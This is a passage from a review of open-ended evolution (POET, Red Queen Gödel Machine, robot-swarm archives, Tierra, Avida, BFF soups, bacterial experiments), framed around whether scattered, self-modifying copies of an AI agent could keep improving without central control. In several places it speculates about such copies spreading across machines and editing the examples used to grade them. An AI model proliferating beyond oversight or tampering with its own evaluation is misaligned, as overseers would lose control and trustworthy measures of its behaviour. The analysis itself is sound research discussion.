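The courses also preserve variety. An agent only has to be the best on its own course, so a fast runner that cannot jump does not replace a good jumper. The 20 courses resemble the cells of a MAP-Elites grid in this way, except that the search creates them as it runs.

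The novelty check in step 4 needs an archive if the program compares new courses with ones it has removed. As in novelty search, the program would use this archive for comparison but would not draw parents from it.

POET also depends on a curator, a program that tests every agent on every other course. This is practical with 20 pairs, but a thousand copies that all tried one another's solutions would need almost a million tests per round. Transfer is easy in POET because all the walkers have the same body and network layout, so one network can directly replace another. Scattered agents that have rewritten their own code may not share a common format.

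People supplied the obstacle types, the scoring rule and the limits for new courses. They also capped the obstacles' size, so POET could eventually run out of harder courses to make. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original demonstration still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Mazes and robots that test each other

POET builds on a simpler system that Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017). The system coevolves two populations, mazes and the neural networks that steer robots through them, so that each changes in response to the other, as parasites and hosts do.

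A robot can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one current robot solves it. This rule is a minimal criterion, meaning that the robots and mazes that meet it are not ranked. Suppose robot 1 solves only maze A, robot 2 solves mazes A and B, and no robot solves maze C. Both robots can reproduce, and robot 2 gets no extra credit for its second maze. Mazes A and B can reproduce, but maze C cannot.

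*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that a single run kept producing new, varied and increasingly complex mazes, along with robots that could solve them, without a novelty score, a description of behaviour or an archive of past behaviours. The search keeps only the current populations of mazes and robots. An old maze continues to test new robots for as long as it stays in its population.

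Of these systems, this one comes closest to a population without a curator. Nobody has to rank the robots, because each robot only has to solve one maze. Scattered copies of an AI agent might face a similar test if each copy kept running as long as at least one person found it useful.

But the weak test has drawbacks. Once a robot has solved a maze, nothing rewards it for finding a better route. The system also discards any maze that no current robot can solve, even if a robot could solve it after a little training. POET might keep such a maze and train an agent on it. According to Wang and colleagues, mazes in the simpler system can therefore become more complex only through drift, which is random change that selection does not favour. And as long as one easy maze remains, a robot can pass by solving that maze alone, so more complex mazes don't guarantee that the typical robot has become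 more capable.

Brant and Stanley also chose a way of describing mazes that lets them become more complex, defined what counts as solving one, and set the pass marks. Their program ran the tests and made the copies. Scattered copies would need their surroundings to provide all of this.

### How drift could make a population more evolvable

Lehman and Stanley argued in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013) that drift can make a population better at producing new forms, an ability they call evolvability. Their explanation requires only that offspring inherit evolvability from their parents, not that evolvable organisms outcompete the others.

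In a simple model, equal numbers of fast and slow lineages move at random along a line of possible designs. In each generation, a fast lineage has a 40% chance of moving one step in a random direction, and a slow lineage has a 10% chance. After 100 generations, about one in ten fast lineages is more than ten steps from the start, compared with about one in a thousand slow ones. Almost all the unusual designs therefore belong to fast lineages, even though the two kinds are still equally common.

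The balance changes if distant designs open up new niches, ways of living that no organism yet uses. A lineage that reaches an empty niche can multiply until the niche is full. Fast lineages reach empty niches first more often, so their descendants become more common in the whole population. Lehman and Stanley showed in a series of simulations that drift and niche founding can together raise evolvability without any pressure to outcompete other organisms.

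For scattered agents, an empty niche might be a kind of work that no copy does yet, or a type of machine that no copy can run on yet. An agent that changes readily would be more likely to find an empty niche. The population could then become better at adapting without an archive or anyone choosing the parents.

The argument applies to software only if there is a continuing supply of empty niches and lineages survive their changes. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code, even though the system kept a full archive. If most changes are harmful, a lineage that changes four times as often will also break more often, which could cancel its advantage. Evolvability is also different from skill, since a population can spread into many new niches without getting better at any particular task.

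### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies coevolution to language-model agents, which improve alongside the evaluators that grade them. The name comes from biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

Each version in the search is a set of editable code for several agents. One agent might write scientific papers, another review them, and a third edit the code of all three agents. The program uses one fixed reviewer to grade the writers for a set period, then compares that reviewer with newer ones on papers that people have accepted or rejected. A newer reviewer replaces it only if it scores higher.

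An evaluator's score is a deliberately low estimate of its true accuracy, so a short run of luck is unlikely to put a poor evaluator in charge. The score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* is the number of correct judgements and *F* the number of wrong ones. An evaluator that is right in all 5 cases scores 0.61, while one that is right in all 50 scores 0.94.

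When the Red Queen Gödel Machine switches to a new evaluator, it deletes every score that depended on the old one. It still has a full archive, because it keeps the agents and their past work, and it grades an old agent again only if the search returns to it. It chooses parents from that archive by the combined success of each agent and its descendants. Iacob and colleagues did not test a version without the archive, so their results are about changing the evaluator.

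A fixed evaluator can stop being useful. In one test, a reviewer that never changed eventually accepted all 75 papers used to guide the search, so it could no longer separate better writers from worse ones. In the main experiment, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from writers produced by the system with changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% for a search that used a fixed reviewer and a similar amount of computation. One of the four panel reviewers came from the system under test, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. No human experts judged the papers.

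The gains in programming amounted to only a few tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the system's best agent solved 82.1% of the 28 tasks in the final test and the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166. For mathematical proofs, the full system's writer scored 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.64 when the grader could not change, but the 95% intervals overlap (2.55–4.67 and 1.74–3.55). Letting the evaluator change looks promising, especially for work with no automatic test, but these results do not establish how much it helps.

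The system also keeps a small archive of its reviewers' mistakes. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. The Red Queen system countered this bias by saving the AI-written papers that each reviewer had accepted when it replaced that reviewer. It then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting those papers. Its final reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers. But it agreed with the human decisions on only 80% of a separate set of papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

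A fixed set of human decisions or test results keeps these evaluators tied to the task as they change. Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators can drift if that set is weak or biased. Scattered copies that graded one another could each carry the same set of examples, since a few hundred labelled papers take up little space. This would give them a common standard without a shared archive. But a copy that can edit its own files could also change the examples, and its score would then be a poor measure of its skill.

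## Robot swarms in which each robot carries its own archive

All the searches described so far rely on one program that can reach every candidate. A robot swarm may have no such program, because the robots' radios often reach only nearby robots. In the field of embodied evolution, each robot therefore runs its own part of the search while it works. This makes a swarm a closer model of the thousand scattered copies than POET or the Darwin Gödel Machine.

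### Programs that spread from robot to robot

One of the simplest methods is mEDEA, short for "minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation". Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced it in 2010 in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*. Each robot has one control program, which is a list of numbers that sets the weights of a neural network. Every robot repeats the same steps:

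1. Run the program for a fixed time, called a lifetime, and broadcast it to any robot within range.
2. Store the programs that arrive from other robots.
3. At the end of the lifetime, delete the current program.
4. Pick one of the received programs at random, change it slightly, empty the list and start again.

A robot that has received nothing stops and waits for another robot to pass.

The original version has no task score, so programs compete only through the number of robots they reach. Suppose every robot receives five programs in a lifetime. A program that reached ten robots will have two successors on average (10 × 1/5), while one that reached three will have 0.6. This selection disappears if every robot receives every other robot's program. In a swarm of 100, each program would reach 99 robots and have one successor on average (99 × 1/99), however its robot had behaved. Bredeche,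 Montanier and colleagues point out in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* that programs would then change only by random drift.

The experiment used 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations, the robots only had to avoid obstacles and meet one another. For the next 75, they also had to collect food, and a robot that ran out of energy stopped and lost its program. Across 100 runs, the number of active robots rose, dropped when the food requirement began, and then recovered. The swarm died out in only three runs.

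The robots in the second stage learned to travel long distances and, in some conditions, to steer towards food. Nothing rewarded them for eating, but a robot without energy could not broadcast. They gathered only about as much energy as they used, possibly because gathering more would have left less time to meet other robots. Skill at a task can therefore spread without a curator when that skill keeps a program running, though perhaps only up to the level that survival requires.

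Bredeche and colleagues then tested whether later programs were better at spreading. They took ten programs from ten different generations of the same stage, copied each into ten robots, and switched off the random changes. After 100 generations they counted how many robots each program controlled. Across about 1,000 of these contests in each stage, later programs spread further than early ones, so the population had improved without being managed, at least at spreading. The contests don't show whether the later programs combined several earlier gains or descended from one lucky find.

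### How a swarm loses its alternatives

In another experiment, Bredeche and colleagues added a "sun" that the robots could sense but that gave them no energy, and moved it to the opposite end of the arena every 50 generations. Many swarms learned to gather near it, which made it a reliable meeting place. In a sample of runs checked by hand, 85% of the swarms with at least 50 robots ended with every robot heading for the sun. Such a swarm is stable but has lost any other strategies it once had.

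A smaller swarm can lose the successful strategy too. In a trial with 19 real robots, many had started to gather near the sun, but the behaviour disappeared after about 400 seconds and the number of active robots fell to eight. Sun-following later returned and all 19 robots became active, but the swarm had no saved copy of the earlier programs to go back to. The real robots also had a safeguard that gave a new random program to any robot inactive for five generations.

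Later methods added scores and longer memories. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) uses a variant of mEDEA in which each robot broadcasts its task score along with its program. *Achieving Connectivity Between Wide Areas Through Self-Organising Robot Swarm Using Embodied Evolution* (2018) describes odNEAT, in which each robot keeps a collection of programs it has received and a separate list of programs that failed. When a robot's energy runs too low, it adds its current program to the list of failures and makes a new one from the collection. The collection is a small local archive, since one robot holds it and shares it only through the robots it meets.

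### Four ways to merge local archives

*Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Hart, Steyven and Paechter, 2018) introduces EDQD ("embodied distributed quality diversity"), a method that gives each robot a full grid like the one MAP-Elites uses. Each robot stores the best program it has found for each cell, and it broadcasts this whole archive instead of its current program. At the end of a lifetime, it picks a program from the archives it has received, changes it slightly and runs it.

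A past program can therefore become a parent again even if no robot is running it, whereas in mEDEA a program that no robot picks is lost.

Hart and colleagues compared four rules for using the archives. When robots merge archives, they keep the higher-scoring program in each grid cell.

| Rule | Where a robot gets its next program | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| R | One received archive, chosen at random | The best programs it has run itself |
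| M1 | All archives received in that lifetime, merged | The best programs it has run itself |
| M2 | All archives it has ever received, merged | The best programs it has run itself, plus a private memory of the merged archives |
| M3 | All archives received in that lifetime, merged with its own | One archive that combines its own programs with those it received |

The rules also affect how far a program can spread. Suppose robot A meets robot B, and B later meets robot C. Under R, M1 and M2, B broadcasts only programs it has run itself, so C can receive a changed version of A's program but not the original. Under M3, B can pass A's program on to C unchanged.

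### The experiment with 200 robots

The robots collected red and blue tokens in a circular arena and scored one point for each token of either colour. The grid sorted programs by how far the robot got from its starting point and by the ratio of red to blue tokens it collected. Each trait had 15 levels, giving 225 cells. Hart and colleagues ran every method 30 times, with 200 simulated robots and 1,000 generations per run.

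The experiments compared EDQD with a version of mEDEA in which robots received only current programs and favoured those with higher scores. The measure was how many different cells the robots' current behaviours occupied at the end of each run. The median was 69 for mEDEA, and 87, 94, 91 and 93 for EDQD under rules R, M1, M2 and M3. All four rules did significantly better than mEDEA, and R did significantly worse than the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. For comparison, 200 robots placed in the 225 cells at random would occupy about 133.

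In the runs that Hart and colleagues show in detail, mEDEA lost variety quickly and ended with a cluster of high-scoring behaviours in the middle of the grid. EDQD's behaviours covered a wider area, but those near the edges often scored less. The lower scores are partly unavoidable, since a robot that collects only red tokens ignores half of what is available.

The programs in M3's local archives were good for their cells as well as varied. Hart and colleagues divided each program's score by the best score any run had achieved in the same cell. By this measure, the typical local archive under M3 scored higher than those under the other rules, and higher than the programs the mEDEA robots were running at the end.

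### What the full grid proves

Hart and colleagues also merged the 200 local archives into one after the runs ended. They show one run for each rule, and in each of these the merged archive filled all 225 cells. The swarm as a whole had kept a program for every kind of behaviour in the grid without a central store during the run.

The robots could not use this merged archive, just as no single coding agent could use its population's combined score. Hart and colleagues suggest that robots could regroup occasionally, merge their archives and share the result, but the swarm would then have a central archive again, at least briefly.

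Filling the grid is also less impressive than it seems, because a run with 200 robots and 1,000 generations could test up to 200,000 programs, or almost 900 for each cell. Hart and colleagues compared the merged archives only with the programs that the mEDEA robots were running in the last generation. A fair comparison would also sort every program the mEDEA robots had tried into a grid.

More importantly, the robots did all four of the archive's jobs themselves. They kept old programs, scored them, protected variety and reused old programs as parents for new ones. But designers had already made the curator's main decisions by choosing the two traits, the scoring rule and the way to merge archives, and every robot followed the same instructions. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must know beforehand which traits might be useful. Scattered AI agents might rewrite these rules,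 and two agents with different grids or scoring rules could not easily merge their archives.

Lucky scores are already a problem in MAP-Elites and could do more harm here. A robot's score depends partly on where the tokens and the other robots happen to be. Merging compares stored scores without repeating the test, so a lucky program can displace better ones in archive after archive. Rule M3 would spread such mistakes furthest. When other robots pick a program, they test only a changed version of it.

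Storage would be less of an obstacle. Each program in the experiment had 126 weights, so even a full archive held about 28,000 numbers. AI agents that used the same base model could exchange only their code and notes, which are far smaller than the model. A harder problem is that machines break down or go offline. The simulated swarm always had 200 robots, so the experiment did not test what happens when a robot is destroyed along with its archive.

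The experiment measured variety and did not test for cumulative improvement. Such a test would need a record of each program's ancestry and a harder task, because gathering tokens does not involve a series of skills that each build on the last.

### Variety without any archive

Unlike robots in the comparison method, EDQD's robots stored old programs and picked programs at random from a varied grid instead of favouring high scores. Either difference could have increased variety.

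*Seeking Specialization Through Novelty in Distributed Online Collective Robotics* (Boumaza, 2022) helps separate the two. Its robots had no archive and emptied their lists after every lifetime, as in mEDEA. Under one rule, each robot picked the received program that differed most from the others. To measure the differences, the robot fed the same 128 sets of made-up sensor readings to every program and compared how each would have made it move. This method compares all the programs under the same conditions and doesn't need traits chosen for a particular task.

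Boumaza ran 200 simulated robots for 500 generations on a similar task, with 64 runs for each rule. Choosing the most different program produced far more distinct behaviours than choosing by score. Some robots collected only red tokens and others only black ones. Between two and five of the original lineages survived to the end, whereas under the score-based rules one lineage took over the whole swarm.

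A population can therefore keep several lineages apart without storing old versions, if its members prefer unfamiliar programs. In Boumaza's experiment, however, the swarm that ignored scores collected the fewest tokens. When he had robots select programs by both score and difference, the swarm collected about as many tokens as it did under a moderate score-based rule and kept several lineages alive, but most robots still behaved in similar ways. Boumaza suspects that each robot had too few programs to choose from, and he names the lack of an archive as an issue for future work. A local archive would give each robot more choice, which may be its main advantage when robots meet rarely.

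### Harder tasks and real robots

*The Impact of Morphological Diversity in Robot Swarms* (Mkhatshwa and Nitschke, 2023) tested EDQD on a task that required cooperation. A swarm of 100 simulated robots had to push blocks into a target area, and moving a block took one to five robots, depending on which of five types it was. In the easiest setting, 30 of the 50 blocks needed only one robot, while in the hardest, 30 needed five.

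They also developed two extensions. One let the swarm's sensors change along with its control programs. The other gave each robot a second local archive for different combinations of sensors. Over 20 runs of 100 generations, the original method and the two extensions found similar numbers of behaviours in the easiest setting. In the hardest setting, the version with two archives found the most, and Mkhatshwa and Nitschke report that the added diversity also helped with the task. Local archives can therefore work on a harder task than token gathering. But all three methods had them, so the comparison does not show how much the archives contributed.

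Hart and colleagues hoped that a varied swarm would cope better with change, such as the loss of all the blue tokens, but they did not test this in 2018. Bossens and Tarapore (2020) provide some support in *QED*, which studied swarms of ten simulated robots with faulty sensors or motors. Searching a stored collection of varied programs for a replacement reduced the effect of the faults by a factor of two to three. However, a central program had built that collection before the robots started work, using about 2.4 million tests, roughly twelve times as many as one of Hart's runs used.

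*Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that found varied, high-scoring solutions to simulated robot tasks without an archive or a preset range of behaviours. The method divided the solutions into species that evolved separately and trained them to be both different and effective. This avoided the need to choose traits in advance, but the solutions did not spread through chance meetings between robots.

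Some experiments on physical robots also use central control. In *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024), evolution ran entirely on the robots' own computers, but one robot acted as the master. It sent programs to the others, collected their scores, selected the best program and produced the next ones. The researchers kept this robot outside the arena because a hardware fault in it could have ended the experiment.

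## Self-replicating programs in Tierra, Avida and random code

Even robots that spread their own programs, as in mEDEA, rely on a copying routine that designers wrote and the search cannot change. In some computer worlds, the programs contain the instructions for copying, so the way they reproduce can evolve too. Programs that copy themselves faster or last longer leave more descendants, without anyone choosing the parents.

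### Shrinking programs and parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a virtual computer for programs of this kind. He used a virtual machine partly so that the evolving programs could not become viruses on real ones. He wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could copy itself and do nothing else, and put it in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The system then works as follows:

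1. Each program gets short turns on the processor.
2. During its turns, a program measures its own length, requests a free block of memory and copies itself there, one instruction at a time.
3. The finished copy becomes a separate program with its own turns.
4. Random errors change some instructions, both during copying and in memory.
5. When the memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs. It tends to delete the oldest first, and programs that make errors sooner.

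This procedure does not score programs on a task. Ray argued that selection by a preset score can never be as creative as natural selection, because the programs are not free to develop new ways of exploiting one another.

The rules still favoured programs of certain lengths. When every turn was equally long, short programs finished copying sooner and took over. In such runs, the programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and the processor steps needed for one copy fell from 839 to 146. When each program's turn was proportional to its length, short programs lost this advantage, and programs of 400 to 800 instructions eventually took over.

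Programs in Tierra cannot overwrite one another, but they can run one another's code. In one program, a mutation changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions, so it left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could use a nearby program's copying routine, which made it a parasite.

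Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame the resistance. Other programs made the parasites copy the host's code instead of their own, which drove the parasites to extinction. The descendants of these programs could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, until cheats of 27 instructions exploited this cooperation. This all took about a billion processor steps. Several of these adaptations were useful only because of an earlier one; resistance, for example, has no use until parasites exist. Adaptations in Tierra therefore built on one another, at least for a while, without a curator.

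Parasites may have helped preserve variety, as an archive does. In one test without mutations, a community started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million steps. When the same community also contained a parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. This was a single comparison, so it is only suggestive.

Tierra also saved more than 29,000 successful new programs to disk over several days. The running population never used them, so they served only as a log.

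Ray described these communities as showing open-ended evolution, but Lehman and Stanley were among the later researchers who judged that Tierra had stopped producing novelty. Some of the original results support this judgment. Runs in which programs shrank stopped at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, even when given much more time. The populations that reached 400 to 800 instructions were still in roughly that range at the end of the longest runs. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

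### Rewards for simple functions in Avida

Avida is a similar world in which programs can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability evolves.

Programs earned rewards for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which takes two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions that move the data in the right order.

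The simplest functions doubled a program's processor time, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program that performed several functions received the product of their rewards. For example, one that performed NOT (×2), NAND (×2) and AND (×4) ran 16 times as fast as an equally long program that performed none. Repeating a function did not increase a program's processor time further.

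Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but performed none of the functions. Whenever a program reproduced, its offspring replaced a neighbour or the parent, so the population stayed the same size. Lenski and colleagues ran each population for the equivalent of about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations and changed only the rewards.

| Rewards | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
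|---|---|---|
| All nine functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

In the middle group, Lenski and colleagues removed the rewards for each simpler function and each pair of them in turn. EQU still evolved at least once in each of these 36 environments, so no single function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% was not statistically significant, but the drop to zero was.

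Populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in populations with all nine rewards. Selection did not preserve the simpler abilities from which EQU could develop.

Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th change from the ancestor, in a program of 60 instructions. They disabled each instruction in turn and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. Twenty-seven of the 35 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of those were in place before EQU appeared. The program also needed 22 of the 35 for simpler functions. This is direct evidence of cumulative improvement, because the last mutation produced EQU only in a program that had kept many earlier mutations.

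The populations did this without an archive. But people had designed the rewards that assessed variants in its place. They had chosen a series of functions that could build on one another, and Avida checked every answer perfectly.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. That is a good answer for a study of evolution, but it leaves open whether the surroundings of scattered copies of an AI agent would reward the right intermediate skills. A copy that learned to search files slightly better would need to last longer or spread further as a result, even if it could not yet complete a whole project.

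### Harmful mutations on the way to EQU

Of the first 111 changes towards EQU in the traced lineage, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful changes reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of those two mutations came immediately before EQU and halved the program's reward by destroying its ability to perform NAND. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplies the reward by 32, but destroyed AND, which multiplies it by 4. The reward therefore rose eightfold in that step, to four times its level before the harmful mutation.

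The harmful mutation may have survived just by luck, because a very good one happened to follow it. Lenski and colleagues tested this by reversing the harmful mutation in the program that performed EQU, and the program lost the function. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful mutation immediately before it, and reversing that mutation destroyed EQU in three.

The evidence that these three mutations were stepping stones is stronger than the evidence for the low-scoring ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where nobody tested whether the descendants needed the changes that had lowered their ancestors' scores.

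*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) compared populations of digital organisms that could not accumulate harmful mutations with populations that could. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Some harmful mutations had helped them cross fitness valleys that they could not otherwise have crossed.

In a blog post about the work, Covert added that evolution can stall without these rare events, possibly for very long periods, and that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful. A scattered agent that tested every edit and undid the harmful ones would therefore avoid a lot of damage but also lose some routes to larger improvements.

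Such routes can also be lost quickly without an archive. In the traced lineage, only two programs ever had the version without NAND, and one of them or a descendant had to acquire the next mutation before both lines died out. How often this happens depends partly on the population's size and mutation rate.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that a person had written. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying programs could also arise from random code.

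Their main experiments used BFF, an extension of a very small programming language called Brainfuck. The population, or "soup", contained 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions. In every round, or epoch, the system did the following:

1. Pair the programs at random and join each pair end to end.
2. Run the joined string as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself.
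3. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the soup.

In the standard version, a few characters also changed at random. The system never scored programs and had no command for copying an entire program. A program could spread only if its own code wrote a copy of itself over its partner.

The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one program compress much more than random text. Takeovers occurred within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. They were about as frequent without random mutations, so the programs' changes to one another were enough to cause takeovers.

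Without an archive, a useful program can easily disappear before it spreads. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one hand-written copier to a random soup, copiers took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. A new copier could land in the second half of a pair, where its partner's code might overwrite it before it had made a copy.

The programming language strongly affected whether copiers took over. In a version of Forth, where a single instruction could copy itself, almost every soup had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, none did. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, but again none appeared. In both versions, copiers spread readily when a person added one to the soup, so the obstacle was forming the first one.

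Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs ran together and changed one another. Two years later, some of the same researchers challenged this explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a test that identified copiers directly, without waiting for them to take over the soup. The soup produced its first copier after about 5 million tested programs on average, while drawing completely random programs took about 29 million. But drawing random programs took only about 450,000 when half of the characters in each were instructions.

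This comparison depends heavily on how likely each character is to be drawn. Knierim and colleagues made small random changes to existing programs at a rate similar to the soup's. When they drew every character with equal probability, the search took hundreds of millions of programs. Small changes also beat the soup when the distribution was chosen to suit the language. Random changes can therefore find a first copier quickly if the distribution is well chosen, but here people who understood the language chose it.

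Copiers still needed interaction between programs to spread. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build new strings from pieces that other programs had already copied and joined. Copiers kept appearing but no longer took over the soup. Random search could therefore find a useful program but not make it common.

### What improved after copying began

Copying kept evolving after it first appeared. *Computational Life* also included soups that used the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. In these soups, programs that copied themselves a little at a time usually took over first, and more robust ones that used a block-copy instruction later replaced them.

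In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to this world. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs among 32 separate grids, or niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1. In each epoch, the system tested a program on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of being chosen to run with a partner. Passing raised that chance to as much as 100%, with a deduction for slow calculation. Correct answers therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but it still needed code that could make the copy.

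The early copiers needed all 32 bytes of a program, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, even though the researchers rewarded correct answers. The number rose again when block copiers took over, because they needed only a few bytes for copying.

Block copiers also survived mutations better and eventually took over in soups without tasks, but tasks sped this up. Cicala and colleagues then removed the block-copy instruction and closely related instructions. With tasks, the programs evolved a different compact method, a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, that method had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

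Solving the harder calculations depended on contact between the niches. In the standard set-up, 5% of pairings drew the partner from the whole population, so a program from one niche could copy itself into another. When Cicala and colleagues cut off all contact, the programs solved nothing beyond the simplest class, straight-line formulas. Programs were also less likely to solve the harder tasks when contact was very frequent.

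They also gave each task its own isolated population, 32 times as large as a niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. As in Avida, rewarding only the final ability worked less well than also rewarding simpler abilities along the way. In Avida one program could collect several of these rewards, while here each niche rewarded a different task and descendants carried code between niches.

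The useful order of tasks was not obvious beforehand. When Cicala and colleagues trained a population on tasks ordered from easy to hard, it did poorly on the harder ones. It did much better with an order taken from the ancestry of successful programs in earlier runs. This ancestry showed which niches the copied programs came from, but not always which niche had contributed the code that solved the task.

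The population did not get better at the tasks by evolving its own copying method. When the system instead made exact copies automatically, programs could use all their space for calculation and solved more of the harder polynomials. Scattered AI agents would be closer to this second version, because ordinary computer commands can copy their files exactly. But their surroundings would still have to reward useful intermediate skills.

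### Why digital evolution stalls

One explanation is that these worlds are too simple. In Tierra, a program could gain only processor time, memory and whatever it could take from other programs. In Avida, the traced population eventually performed all nine rewarded functions, so no new function could earn a reward. The EQU and linked-niche experiments support this explanation, since changing the rewards or the contact between niches changed what evolved.

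But a longer list of tasks may only delay the plateau. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) raises the harder problem of how a system could keep producing its own new rules without constant outside intervention. Some researchers hope that worlds populated by language models will be richer environments.

A related limit is that BFF programs can rewrite themselves but not the interpreter that runs them, as *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out. The same work notes that programs in Tierra, Avida and similar systems generally do not form lasting partnerships that become new kinds of organism. Tierra's cooperating programs came close in some respects, but programs that exploited their cooperation soon spread among them.

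Another explanation is that computer code is too fragile. Ray pointed out that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. He therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find a piece of code by its pattern instead of its exact address, which made mutations less destructive. The failure of SUBLEQ also shows how much the language can matter, although the difficulty there was getting started. Fragility cannot be the whole explanation, because the EQU experiments in Avida all used the same language and their results still ranged from 23 successes in 50 to none.

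Perhaps the experiments were too small or too short. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible Avida programs of the ancestor's length, and even the populations that tested the most programs tried only tens of millions. In a Tierra run of 15 billion steps, a program evolved a copying loop that handled three instructions at a time, which cut the work per instruction from ten processor steps to six. Cicala and colleagues also say the 32-byte limit restricted what their programs could do, though programs in a larger world with 64 niches handled polynomials up to the sixth degree.

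But more time and space did not always help. Tierra's shrinking programs stayed at their plateaus in longer runs, and the enlarged single-task populations still failed at hard polynomials. In both cases the search lacked a usable next step. Extra time and space probably help most when the environment already offers a series of such steps.

Some systems may also keep producing novelty that researchers fail to measure. Researchers have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some proposed measures make sense only in Avida. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), most definitions also require researchers to decide in advance what kinds of change to look for, but an open-ended system may change in ways nobody expected.

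Both Tierra and BFF had this problem. The Tierra program with the improved copying loop had only 36 instructions, so it would have ranked as simpler by length than its 80-instruction ancestor. In BFF, the compression measure detected copiers only after they had spread through the soup. Knierim and colleagues had to test programs individually to detect copiers that appeared and then died out.

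## Bacteria and the limits on improvement in a population without an archive

Digital populations often stall, but the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that twelve populations of laboratory bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations. The bacteria have no archive, and nobody chooses which cells reproduce. One population evolved an ability that its ancestor could hardly have reached in one step. Researchers could test how this happened because they had kept frozen samples of earlier generations.

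### The long-term experiment

Richard Lenski, who also worked on the EQU experiments in Avida, started the populations in 1988 from a single strain of *Escherichia coli*. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold (6.64 doublings), originally to about 500 million cells. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample, and cells from it can grow again years later.

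The strain reproduces only by dividing. It can't take up DNA from its surroundings and the twelve populations never mix, so a useful mutation passes only from a cell to its descendants. The bacteria resemble the thousand separate machines in this respect. All twelve populations became fitter than their ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The bacteria live on glucose, but the liquid they grow in contains about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. By about 31,500 generations, one population contained cells that could. Shortly after 33,000 generations, these cells became the majority, and the population grew several times larger.

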